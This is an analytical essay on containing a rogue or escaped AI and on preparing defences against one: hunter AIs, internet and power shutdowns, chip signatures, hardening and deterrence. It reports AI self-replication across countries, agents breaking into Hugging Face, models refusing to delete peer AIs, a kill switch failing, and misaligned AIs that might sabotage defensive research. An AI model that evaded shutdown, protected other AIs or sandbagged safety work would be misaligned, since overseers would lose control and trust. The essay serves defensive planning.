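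Suppose a rogue AI has a 50 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. A tightly controlled hunter AI lowers this to 40 per cent but has a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe itself. A freer hunter lowers the rogue AI's chance to 20 per cent but has a 30 per cent chance of causing one. If these risks are independent, the total risk is about 41 per cent with the controlled hunter and 44 per cent with the freer one. The freer hunter would be safer if its own risk were below about 26 per cent. Nobody knows the real figures, and defenders would have to estimate them during a crisis.

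Extra compute might make up for controls that weaken an AI used to hunt a rogue one. The rogue AI may have to steal processing power from many scattered machines while defenders try to remove it, whereas governments could give the hunter whole data centres. If controls made each copy of the hunter a tenth as effective as a copy of the rogue AI, ten times as many copies could do the same work. A major developer could run thousands of times as many copies as an escaped AI with $100,000 a month to spend.

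This advantage helps most when copies can divide up the work, for example by searching thousands of networks at once. It doesn't speed up an official's approval of a plan, and it would be much smaller against an AI that already ran much of the economy. Vermeer thinks compute could make up for the controls only if an AI's ability depends on how much compute it has. The hunter would also need legal permission to enter other people's computers, and it would have to be willing to delete another AI. Some models in the peer-preservation experiments were unwilling to do that.

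Vermeer suggests combining the options: first release hunter programs that fight the AI, then shut down the internet, and use nuclear pulses only as a last resort. The order matters because the later measures could disable the earlier ones. A hunter directed from a data centre can't reach distant machines once the internet is down, and a pulse might destroy the data centre. Defenders might therefore have to put copies of the hunter on important networks before disconnecting those networks from each other.

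### Cutting power and other local measures

Vermeer concludes that current technical tools may not work against an AI that has spread around the world. He finds counter-AI programs more promising, but they are highly speculative. Because sudden action by one country would probably fail, he wants governments and companies to agree on plans before a crisis, so that they could respond quickly in many places at once. He also concludes that preventing such a crisis matters most if nobody has a reliable way to end it.

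He deliberately left out local measures, such as dividing up networks or cutting the power to particular data centres. He also left out deterring, coercing or persuading the AI, though he thinks these would probably be an important part of a full strategy. After a brief look, he excluded high-powered microwave weapons and military strikes on power or computing sites, because they would be hard to use globally.

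His pessimism therefore applies only to a very severe case. An escaped model that needs dozens of linked data-centre chips could run in far fewer places, and the owners could turn off the servers. Cutting the mains supply alone might not be enough, because backup generators could keep a data centre running for days.

Local shutdowns could help even if some failed. Suppose an AI runs in 50 data centres of equal size, and each owner independently has a 95 per cent chance of shutting it down in time. The chance that all 50 succeed is only about 8 per cent, but on average the AI loses 95 per cent of its compute. If it could then double its compute every six months, it would need about 26 months to recover. That would give defenders time to search for the surviving copies, provided those copies couldn't cause a catastrophe in the meantime.

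### Deciding when to act, and who acts

Defenders can use these measures in time only if somebody notices the danger and has the authority to respond. In RAND's 2025 study of emergency preparedness, Somani and colleagues found weaknesses at every stage.

Governments and developers hadn't agreed on which abilities could lead to a loss of control or which signs should worry them. They relied mainly on tests before release and on developers' own monitoring, with little independent checking. Developers' safety frameworks also lacked clear thresholds for declaring an emergency. Ordinary security tools such as firewalls might not contain a capable AI, and containment might fail if the AI controlled substantial resources before anyone noticed.

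The study's main recommendations give developers and governments different jobs:

| Stage | Developers | Governments |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Create standard tests for warning signs and make them more reliable | Agree on a definition and criteria with developers, share information and track compute |
| Escalation | Write procedures for raising the alarm and practise them regularly | Consider compulsory incident reports, and protect employees who report dangers |
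| Containment | Prepare measures that are quick and flexible, and research new ones | Improve the security of model weights and research secrets |

One way to set thresholds is to grade the warning signs. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes a scale in which Level 2 includes isolated incidents in systems that people are using, and Level 3 requires several incidents with a consistent pattern. Level 4 covers widespread incidents, signs that an AI is strategically hiding something, and measurable harm. By Level 5, controls on the AI have failed and few options for containing it remain. Most of the known break-ins of 2026 happened during tests, so governments using such a scale would need to decide beforehand how to count incidents during tests.

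Gruetzemacher matches responses to both the severity and the cause of an incident:

| Severity | Hostile AI | Accident |
|---|---|---|
| Class 0 | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems, counter-AI | Automatic kill switches, isolated environments, human checkpoints |
| Class 1 | Shutting down or dividing networks, denying the AI compute, international action | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, dividing national networks, emergency limits on compute |
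| Class 2 | Shutting down power and other critical infrastructure despite catastrophic harm to people | Shutdowns in several countries, separating infrastructure across borders |

For accidents, he recommends circuit breakers, which stop a process automatically and allow a quick restart. Stock exchanges use them when prices fall too fast. This works for accidents because the danger ends once the systems involved can no longer affect each other. A hostile AI would adapt, so people would have to authorise stronger measures step by step and keep checking the results. In the first hours, defenders may not know which kind of incident they face. The Hugging Face agents attacked the company deliberately, but some simply waited when they lost access.

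Gruetzemacher places counter-AI among the mildest responses, which may be too early. In the example above, the controlled hunter reduced the rogue AI's risk by a fifth. If the rogue AI had only a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the hunter would reduce this to 4 per cent, but its own 1 per cent risk would cancel nearly all the benefit. For small incidents, defenders would need a much safer hunter, or one that could work only on a few chosen machines.

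### Plans and drills by late 2026

China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, according to Zhang, Kodama and colleagues in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). Guidelines from September 2025 define four levels of severity and cover every stage from prevention to recovery. But Zhang and colleagues found that China's AI rules mostly deal with harmful content and security problems rather than catastrophes. Having a plan also doesn't show that officials have practised it.

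European and American rules concentrate on reporting. The European Union's code of practice gives developers two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. California requires a report within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and New York allows 72 hours for safety incidents. Even 24 hours is about nine times as long as Qwen3.6-27B took to copy itself across four countries in the test described earlier. These reports can help officials organise a long response, but they may arrive too late to stop the first spread.

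The American government held its first exercise with companies on AI security incidents in June 2024. HS Today's *CISA, JCDC, Government and Industry Partners Conduct AI Tabletop Exercise* describes a four-hour discussion, organised by the country's cybersecurity agency, in which more than 50 experts practised sharing information after a simulated security incident involving an AI system. That is useful preparation, but it is very different from removing an AI that resists and has spread to many countries.

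RAND has continued to run games about losing control of AI, including 26 games with five scenarios between June 2025 and February 2026. Like Robot Insurgency, these games help identify what officials would need, but they can't show whether a cloud company would answer the phone at night or whether a shutdown command would work. Governments may have tested such things in secret exercises.

Developers have begun preparing too. According to an Axios report reprinted in Ya Libnan's *AI companies plot “the day after”* (2026), senior people at leading AI companies expect a major incident, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, power or water. OpenAI confirmed that its teams discuss a range of scenarios, but said it doesn't treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. Axios reports that the planning focuses on educating members of Congress, whom the companies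 expect to demand tough laws after a disaster.

Some of those laws might require a kill switch for advanced AI, an idea with support from both American parties and some of the industry. Experts told Axios they doubted that anyone could turn off all AI systems, and a developer's switch wouldn't work on modified copies of an open-weight model. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* also mentions a start-up that had to pause its tests after a kill switch failed to stop an agent.

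Governments would still need a way to agree on joint action. Chatham House, a British research institute, proposes preparing agreements in advance for particular kinds of AI emergency, so that countries could adopt them quickly without first negotiating a comprehensive treaty. The players in all four Robot Insurgency runs wanted a private channel with China for discussing a rogue AI. By late 2026, the two governments had announced a channel for AI incidents, but that doesn't settle which data centres each side would switch off or who would give the order.

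## Defences to prepare in advance, and what each requires

Most of the emergency measures that Vermeer examined would be slow, harmful or unreliable, so it would be better to limit in advance what an uncontrolled AI could do. There are five main proposals. Societies could make buildings, software and people harder to attack. They could also help institutions keep working when AI systems fail. Developers could use aligned AI early to strengthen defences. Governments could keep chips and model weights away from dangerous systems. Finally, one state or AI could become strong enough to stop all the others.

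### Hardening buildings, software and people

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, is the best-known supporter of hardening. In *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025), short for "decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration", he wants people to develop technology quickly but give priority to whatever helps them defend themselves. An air filter is a good example because it protects everyone in a room, no matter who released the pathogen.

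In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Buterin applied the idea to the more pessimistic of that forecast's two endings. In that ending, misaligned AI systems secretly infect almost everyone with a dozen pathogens in 2030, then trigger them with a chemical spray, and drones kill the survivors. Buterin objects that the forecast gives its leading AI systems enormous powers but leaves everyone else's defences about where they are today, even though it expects cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories, the second-strongest can install filters, lamps and sensors in buildings.

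He estimates that cleaner air could cut the spread of airborne diseases fourfold, telling people within hours that they are infected could cut it threefold, and mildly strengthening the immune system could cut it 1.5-fold. Together, these would cut it 18-fold, enough to stop even measles, one of the most infectious diseases known, which has an R of about 12 to 18 when nobody is immune. But these figures are guesses, and they assume that everyone is protected. If each measure reached only half of the people or places it should, independently of the others, the three would cut the spread less than threefold, and a disease with an R of 15 would still have an R of about 5.

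Covering nearly everyone would take years. If equipment for homes, schools and workplaces cost $100 per person, protecting eight billion people would cost $800 billion, plus electricity and new filters every year. Buterin accepts that much of this is unrealistic on a short timescale today, but he is arguing about a world in which AI has made building and manufacturing far faster.

Buterin expects defenders to win eventually in computing, because once everyone has AI that is very good at finding flaws, developers can remove them before releasing a program. This is the far end of Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, where the defender has found nearly every flaw. He expects flaws to survive in unimportant software and in programs whose purpose is hard to specify, but not in the code that controls access to a power station. Part of his evidence is a falling trend in bug rates from a survey by an AI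 research tool, which is a weak basis for such a strong conclusion. He also wants chips that their owners can inspect for tampering, which would require factories to redesign their production.

To defend against persuasion, Buterin proposes that people use an AI that runs on their own devices, is loyal to them and warns them about manipulation. A Taiwanese app already checks messages for scams and rumours. Because few people may adopt such tools quickly, he suggests starting with politicians, civil servants and key company employees.

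These defences work only if local authorities that the hostile AI doesn't control run physical security, the AI can't hack everybody's defences at once, and people still want to defend themselves.

#### Who would build the defences

*Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025) republishes Buterin's essay with comments by Daniel Kokotajlo, *AI 2027*'s lead author. Kokotajlo points out that in his scenario nobody has learned how to make AI loyal to anyone, so the second-strongest AI would also be misaligned, as would the assistant that is supposed to detect manipulation. In the same discussion, the AI safety researcher Abram Demski argued that misaligned systems asked to develop defences could build poor versions of the ones that would stop them.

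Tom Davidson, another researcher, thought people might catch such sabotage. A company could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defences and have human experts make their own list. If the AI had missed good ideas, the company could treat this as a warning and train the AI to stop holding back. Kokotajlo replied that an AI could run many impressive defensive projects while neglecting the few that mattered, and that people would disagree about whether this was suspicious. Lukas Finnveden, who also commented on Christiano's essay, thought it would make a difference if the whole company distrusted its AI. Kokotajlo accepted this, but expected the company's leaders to trust the AI.

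They also disagreed about how far behind an aligned AI could safely be. Kokotajlo thought a six-month gap would probably be fatal. He would be more hopeful if several companies were within three months of the leader, but he expected aligning an AI to take longer than that. Davidson considered six months tolerable, because a takeover and the defences against it both require physical construction that takes years. His argument is stronger for filters and factories than for hacking, where models can go from failing a test to always passing it within six months.

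Even successful hardening might not stop misaligned AI from gaining power. Kokotajlo gives the example of France, which might protect its power grid from hackers but would still face an army of robots built in the United States and China. He agrees that Buterin's measures could prevent a sudden, total defeat, but does not agree that they would win the war that followed.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, doubts that people would build the defences in time. He asked why nobody, before chatbots began encouraging delusions, had made an AI to talk people out of them. The experiment on conspiracy theories shows that AI can help with a related problem, but his criticism is about who pays for a defence before a disaster. Buterin replies in part that some defences already have buyers, such as people who want protection from scams.

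### Institutions that keep working when AI fails

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect fewer sudden changes. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI to electricity and the internet and expect its effects to take decades because organisations adopt new technology slowly. They think people can keep control of advanced AI with ordinary methods, such as audits, limited permissions and systems that fail safely.

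"AI as Normal Technology" argues that safety shouldn't depend mainly on how a model behaves. A model that writes a persuasive email may lack the context to distinguish advertising from fraud, but an email provider can check the sender and block suspicious links. The paper also opposes limiting AI to a few providers, because a society that depends on so few is more fragile when one of them fails.

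This position requires institutions to learn faster than AI becomes dangerous. An AI that breaks into a company doesn't have to wait for the company to adopt it, as OpenAI's agents showed at Hugging Face. But ordinary security work at OpenAI could have kept those agents off the internet. The incident supports Narayanan and Kapoor's choice of methods more than it supports their expectation that there will be time to use them.

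Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for RAND, also expects institutions to face frequent accidents. He borrows from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that accidents are inevitable in complicated systems whose parts affect each other quickly. Jackson recommends measures at several levels:

- People can keep some money in an account that no AI agent can use.
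- Companies can limit how many orders an agent may place in an hour, and prepare to cut themselves off from outside networks.
- Power and water companies can keep the ability to operate by hand.
- Data centres can develop ways to find and stop one customer's AI without shutting down everyone else's.

The players in Robot Insurgency had no way to shut machines down selectively, so the measure for data centres could be especially useful. Companies can introduce limits on agents within weeks, but rebuilding manual controls may take years, and staff have to keep practising with them. Companies will be tempted to stop paying for this after a few years without an incident.

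Jackson argues that resilience could pay for itself because countries and companies with fewer accidents will eventually overtake those that adopted advanced AI first. Suppose AI brings the leading country benefits worth 100 a year but causes accidents that cost 90. A rival starts two years later with the same benefits but 5 per cent lower accident costs, or 85.5. The leader gains 10 a year and the rival 14.5, so the rival's total gain overtakes the leader's about 6.4 years after the leader started. If accidents cost the leader only 20, a rival with the same 5 per cent advantage would not catch up until 162 years after the leader started. The financial argument is therefore strong only when accidents are already very expensive, and by then it may be too late to prepare.

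Companies also have less reason to invest in preventing accidents when accidents can spread between them. Suppose a company has a 10 per cent chance of causing a serious accident each year, and each of its 20 business partners has a 1 per cent chance of passing one on to it. If the company prevented all of its own accidents, its total risk would fall only from about 26 to 18 per cent. Jackson suggests that companies act together or that governments take the lead. In a Deloitte survey he cites, only one in five companies that used AI said they had mature arrangements for governing autonomous agents.

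A hostile AI is harder to prepare for than an accident because it can attack the backup system first. But it cannot control a valve that someone has to turn by hand unless it can deceive or threaten that person.

#### The AGI Rideout strategy

Resilience could also make governments less desperate to win the AI race. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), also for RAND, draws on the Cold War, when each superpower sought the ability to survive a nuclear attack and retaliate, which made striking first less attractive. It proposes that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons, so that it can avoid disaster whoever leads. The strategy wouldn't slow AI development or try to win the race.

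Resilience can work only if a country can survive falling behind. If the first country to build AGI could disarm all the others within weeks, a rival's resilience would have to be extraordinary to matter. Frelinger and Mueller want to prepare for several possible futures and keep as many options open as possible, so their approach doesn't depend on the leader's advantage being small.

The strategy has mixed effects on defence against an out-of-control AI. Governments that are less afraid of losing may be more willing to stop and investigate a strange model. But spare data centres and backup power, which protect an AI industry from foreign attack, would also make it harder to shut down an AI that had taken control of them.

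### Using aligned AI before dangerous AI arrives

otto.barten and Martin distinguish defences that need no AI, those that need AI too weak to take over the world, and those that need AI powerful enough to do so. Air filters need no AI, and existing models can already find software flaws. Only the third kind, such as Vermeer's hunter/killer AI, would require people to trust an AI that could defeat them.

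Carlsmith's 2025 essay *AI for AI safety* describes how developers could use AI before it reaches that level. He says AI labour could improve methods for making AI safe, the ability to judge how dangerous a system is, and the ability to hold back from building or using systems that are too dangerous. He hopes for a period when AI systems can help greatly with all three but can't yet overpower the people using them.

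Karnofsky suggests that while less careful developers catch up, careful ones could use their AI to find and repair security flaws, watch for dangerous systems and do work that an uncontrolled AI might otherwise be paid for. otto.barten and Martin call this last measure "economic niche occupation". It would lower the income of an AI that rents its own chips, but it wouldn't stop one that steals them.

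Defenders gain more the longer this period lasts and the more AI they use for defence. If AI makes defensive research five times as fast for 18 months, defenders get seven and a half years' worth of research. If developers assign only a tenth as much AI to it, so that research goes 1.4 times as fast, they get about two years' worth. Assigning more AI to defence uses computing power and delays products, so companies in a close race may choose the smaller amount. Defences such as filters must also be built and installed, which goes more slowly than research.

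AI that speeds up safety research will probably also speed up the development of more dangerous AI, so using it for defence helps only if developers restrain themselves or if safety research speeds up more. The AI might also sabotage the research. People can reduce this danger by giving it work that is easy to check, such as repairing a flaw it can demonstrate, and by having another developer's model review the results. It is much harder to check whether a new method would keep a future, smarter AI aligned.

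Davidson also suggested making deals with misaligned AIs, for example by paying one to report the others. He thought people might be better at keeping promises because they can rely on courts, while AIs planning a takeover are planning to break the law. Another commenter, Thane Ruthenis, replied that people couldn't enforce a deal with a superintelligent AI, which would betray them once it no longer needed them. Finnveden liked offering deals but doubted they would reliably prevent a takeover. An AI that wanted only a modest payment might accept a deal, but one that wanted as much as possible would expect to get more by taking over.

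### Keeping chips and weights from dangerous systems

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that governments limit access to advanced chips, which an uncontrolled AI would need, and to model weights, which a thief would need to release one. Governments would keep track of the chips, and developers would protect their weights much as armed forces protect secrets.

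A chip can help prove where it is by answering signals from a trusted server. Signals can't travel faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second, so a chip that answers within two thousandths must be within 300 kilometres of the server. This could show that somebody had smuggled a chip to another country, but not whether the person renting it worked for an AI. Cloud companies would have to check who their customers are to find that out.

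Protecting a model's weights mostly means restricting who and what can copy them. A developer could limit how fast data can leave a building, so that transferring a large model out would take weeks and staff would have time to notice. The limit also has to apply to the AI systems that run the building's security, and it doesn't protect weights that a developer has already published.

Buterin has suggested a stronger measure for emergencies. According to the cryptocurrency news site Bitcoinist, he would require the chips in the most powerful computers to receive signatures from several international bodies every week. The bodies could cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two by withholding their signatures.

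This would take a long time to prepare, because the chips already in use don't have such a switch. Suppose every new chip had one and the total stock of computing power doubled every year. About 90 per cent of computing power would have the switch after 3.3 years, and 99 per cent after 6.6 years. Using the switch could also help an AI running on chips without one. If an uncontrolled AI held a ten-thousandth of the world's computing power on older chips, switching off 99 per cent of the total would raise its share of what was still running to 1 per cent. An attacker that stole the signing keys could also stop defenders from using their own chips.

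#### Deterrence between states

Hendrycks and colleagues also propose a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state tried to gain dominance by building superintelligent AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They would start with methods such as hacking, and attack data centres only if those methods failed. A state that expects this has less reason to race. Preparing for sabotage costs much less than replacing the world's chips, and the most powerful states can probably do some of it already.

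Deterrence requires states to know roughly what their rivals are building, agree on what goes too far, and be able to stop such projects without starting a war. All three conditions are doubtful. A government might mistake an ordinary training run for a bid for dominance, or discover a real bid too late. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, another RAND essay, recommends mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war.

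Supporters of deterrence can reply that states will be tempted to sabotage dangerous projects with or without a theory of deterrence, so clear rules would make mistakes less likely. This is a good argument for discussing the rules in advance, but a weaker one for relying on the threat of sabotage, particularly against an AI that has escaped and has no government behind it to deter.

### One protector with authority over the rest

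Some people think any arrangement with many powerful AI systems will eventually fail. Seth Herd, who writes about AI alignment, concludes that the only workable long-term strategies are probably to stop powerful AI from spreading or to have a benevolent takeover. In such a takeover, a single state or AI would get far enough ahead to find and stop dangerous systems everywhere.

The protector's AI would have to be aligned, and the people who controlled it would have to use it well, perhaps for ever. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) argues that aligned AGI creates a serious risk of catastrophic misuse, and that many current alignment methods plausibly increase it. An AI that reliably does what its controllers want will also help them seize power, unless it has other limits. Suppose the protector's AI has a 10 per cent chance of being misaligned and, if it is aligned,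 a 20 per cent chance of being abused by its controllers. The total risk of misalignment or abuse is 28 per cent, and perfect alignment would reduce it only to 20 per cent.

Buterin's main objection is that a dominant AI removes everyone else's ability to respond if it turns out to be misaligned. He is especially worried about one closely connected to the armed forces. Kokotajlo agrees that building a single dominant AI isn't the only way forward, but he considers it essential that the most powerful AI systems at any time are aligned. He wants countries to regulate AGI together through something like the United Nations Security Council.

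Noah Weinberger, a political science student, answered that the real Security Council would probably block such a treaty because each of its five permanent members has a veto. Vetoes also protect against abuse. To compare the two effects, suppose each of five members independently has a 90 per cent chance of approving a necessary shutdown and a 10 per cent chance of approving an abusive one.

| Members who must agree | Chance of approving a necessary shutdown | Chance of approving an abusive one |
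|---|---|---|
| Any one | 99.999% | 41% |
| Any three | 99.1% | 0.9% |
| All five | 59% | 0.001% |

Requiring three votes works well in this example, but governments rarely decide independently. The strongest member might threaten the others, or all five might ask the same AI for advice. A shared authority would also take years to negotiate, and each member would have to give up some control over its own AI projects. A single country could act sooner if it had a large enough lead, but trying to gain that lead would invite sabotage from its rivals.

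### Whether hardening only buys time

In the discussion below otto.barten and Martin's post, Herd argued that Buterin's defences could work against AGI but not against superintelligent AI, which could invent methods and strategies beyond human ability. He expected the defences to improve safety for "months to years", though he thought that time might be crucial.

A simple calculation supports his estimate. Suppose hardening means an AI must be H times as capable to succeed in an attack, and capability doubles every D months. Hardening then delays a successful attack by D × log2 H months. If D is 4.7, as in UK AISI's February 2026 estimate for hacking tasks, requiring ten times the capability delays success by about 16 months, and requiring a thousand times the capability delays it by just under four years. The UK AISI estimate is based on task length, which is only a rough measure of capability,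 and the real rate of improvement could change.

But this treats hardening as a one-time task. If defenders use better AI to improve their defences as quickly as attackers improve, the delay has no fixed end. Some defences also don't weaken as attackers get smarter. Nobody can hack a valve that has no electronics, and a correct proof that a program lacks a certain flaw stays correct.

A smarter attacker can still look for a way round these defences. The Stuxnet worm damaged Iranian nuclear equipment that had no internet connection, because people carried it in on portable devices. A superintelligent AI might persuade someone to turn the valve, or find a weapon that no one has thought of defending against. UK AISI wrongly expected its Zero Energy network to withstand every model released in 2026, which is a reason to doubt confident claims about how long a particular defence will last.

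Herd is therefore probably right about any fixed set of defences against AI that keeps improving quickly. It is less clear that AI will improve so far beyond human ability, or that defenders would have nothing comparable. Otto Barten replied to Herd that people disagree widely about how powerful AI will become and how it might threaten humanity. Barten therefore wants to prepare both for worlds where defence wins and for worlds where attack does.

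Hardening society is also worthwhile, even if the protection is temporary, because it works against an escaped AI, a hostile state's AI and an open-weight model that a criminal has modified, whereas aligning the leading companies' models protects people only from those models. Hardening could also stop weaker AI systems that attack early because they expect their developers to replace them. It is difficult in practice because modern societies have so much to protect, including weapons, power stations, food, water and internet-connected cars.

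### Which defences support or obstruct each other

The defences fail under different conditions, which is the main reason to combine them.

| Defence | If all leading AI is misaligned | If dangerous weights are public | If governments don't cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardening | Measures built earlier still help | Still works | Works locally |
| Resilient institutions | Manual backups still help | Still work | Work locally |
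| Early use of aligned AI | Fails | Works while defenders have better models | Works if developers take part |
| Denying resources | Can slow the AI down | Only controls on chips help | Works poorly |
| Dominant protector | An AI protector becomes the danger | Needs constant surveillance | Needs overwhelming force |

Denying resources to dangerous systems gives defenders more time to harden everything else. Buterin points out that chips designed to be inspected would help both to keep out hackers and to check that countries were obeying a treaty. Resilience also makes a treaty easier to accept, because a country that can survive a rival's cheating takes less risk by signing.

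The sharpest conflict is over publishing weights. Buterin thinks that defence becomes hopeless when one group gets far ahead, so others need access to good models. Kokotajlo agreed that hostility to open-weight models is becoming riskier. Hugging Face needed an open-weight model to analyse the attack, which supports their view. But another commenter, Yonathan Arbel, noted that people already remove the safeguards from published models. Giving defenders access first, as developers have done with some hacking models, reduces the conflict for a few months. After that, publication probably helps most where defenders can install fixes quickly, and does the most harm in biology, where they can't.

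Buterin and Kokotajlo also disagree about how much defenders should rely on stopping attackers. Buterin wants to put more effort into protecting potential victims, because a powerful AI could take over a central surveillance system and use it against people. Kokotajlo answers that societies prevent murder mainly by catching murderers, since it isn't practical for everyone to wear body armour. He prefers protection where it is possible, but would decide case by case. By that standard, protection seems best for software and indoor air, while dangerous laboratories and large data centres are few enough to inspect.

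### What existed by late 2026

The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in 2022, so resource denial is partly in force between states. But those rules weren't designed to stop an escaped AI from renting chips in an American data centre. Buterin's weekly signatures would do more against such an AI, but they are only a proposal.

Governments have done more to plan for accidents than to make societies resilient. In addition to China's emergency plan and the American and European reporting rules, China's policy for spreading AI through its economy calls for risk monitoring, early warning and emergency response, as Jackson notes. The American AI Action Plan of 2025 promises that the government will lead in evaluating the security risks of advanced models. Jackson's main argument is that the ability to manage AI accidents is a source of national advantage, but he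 found that neither China nor the United States treats it as one.

Some private money has gone into hardening. In January 2026, Buterin set aside 16,384 ether, Ethereum's currency, to spend over several years. MPost's *Vitalik Buterin Allocates 16,384 ETH To Support Open-Source, Secure, And Verifiable Ethereum* (2026) reports that the money will fund software and hardware that anyone can inspect, including secure chips, operating systems and biotechnology, and that his recent projects include air-quality monitoring. The Merkle's *Vitalik Buterin Deploys 16,384 ETH Toward Privacy And Open Infrastructure* valued the sum at more than $45 million. That could pay for prototypes and equipment for early users, but the imagined $100 of equipment for every person on Earth would cost almost 18,000 times as much.
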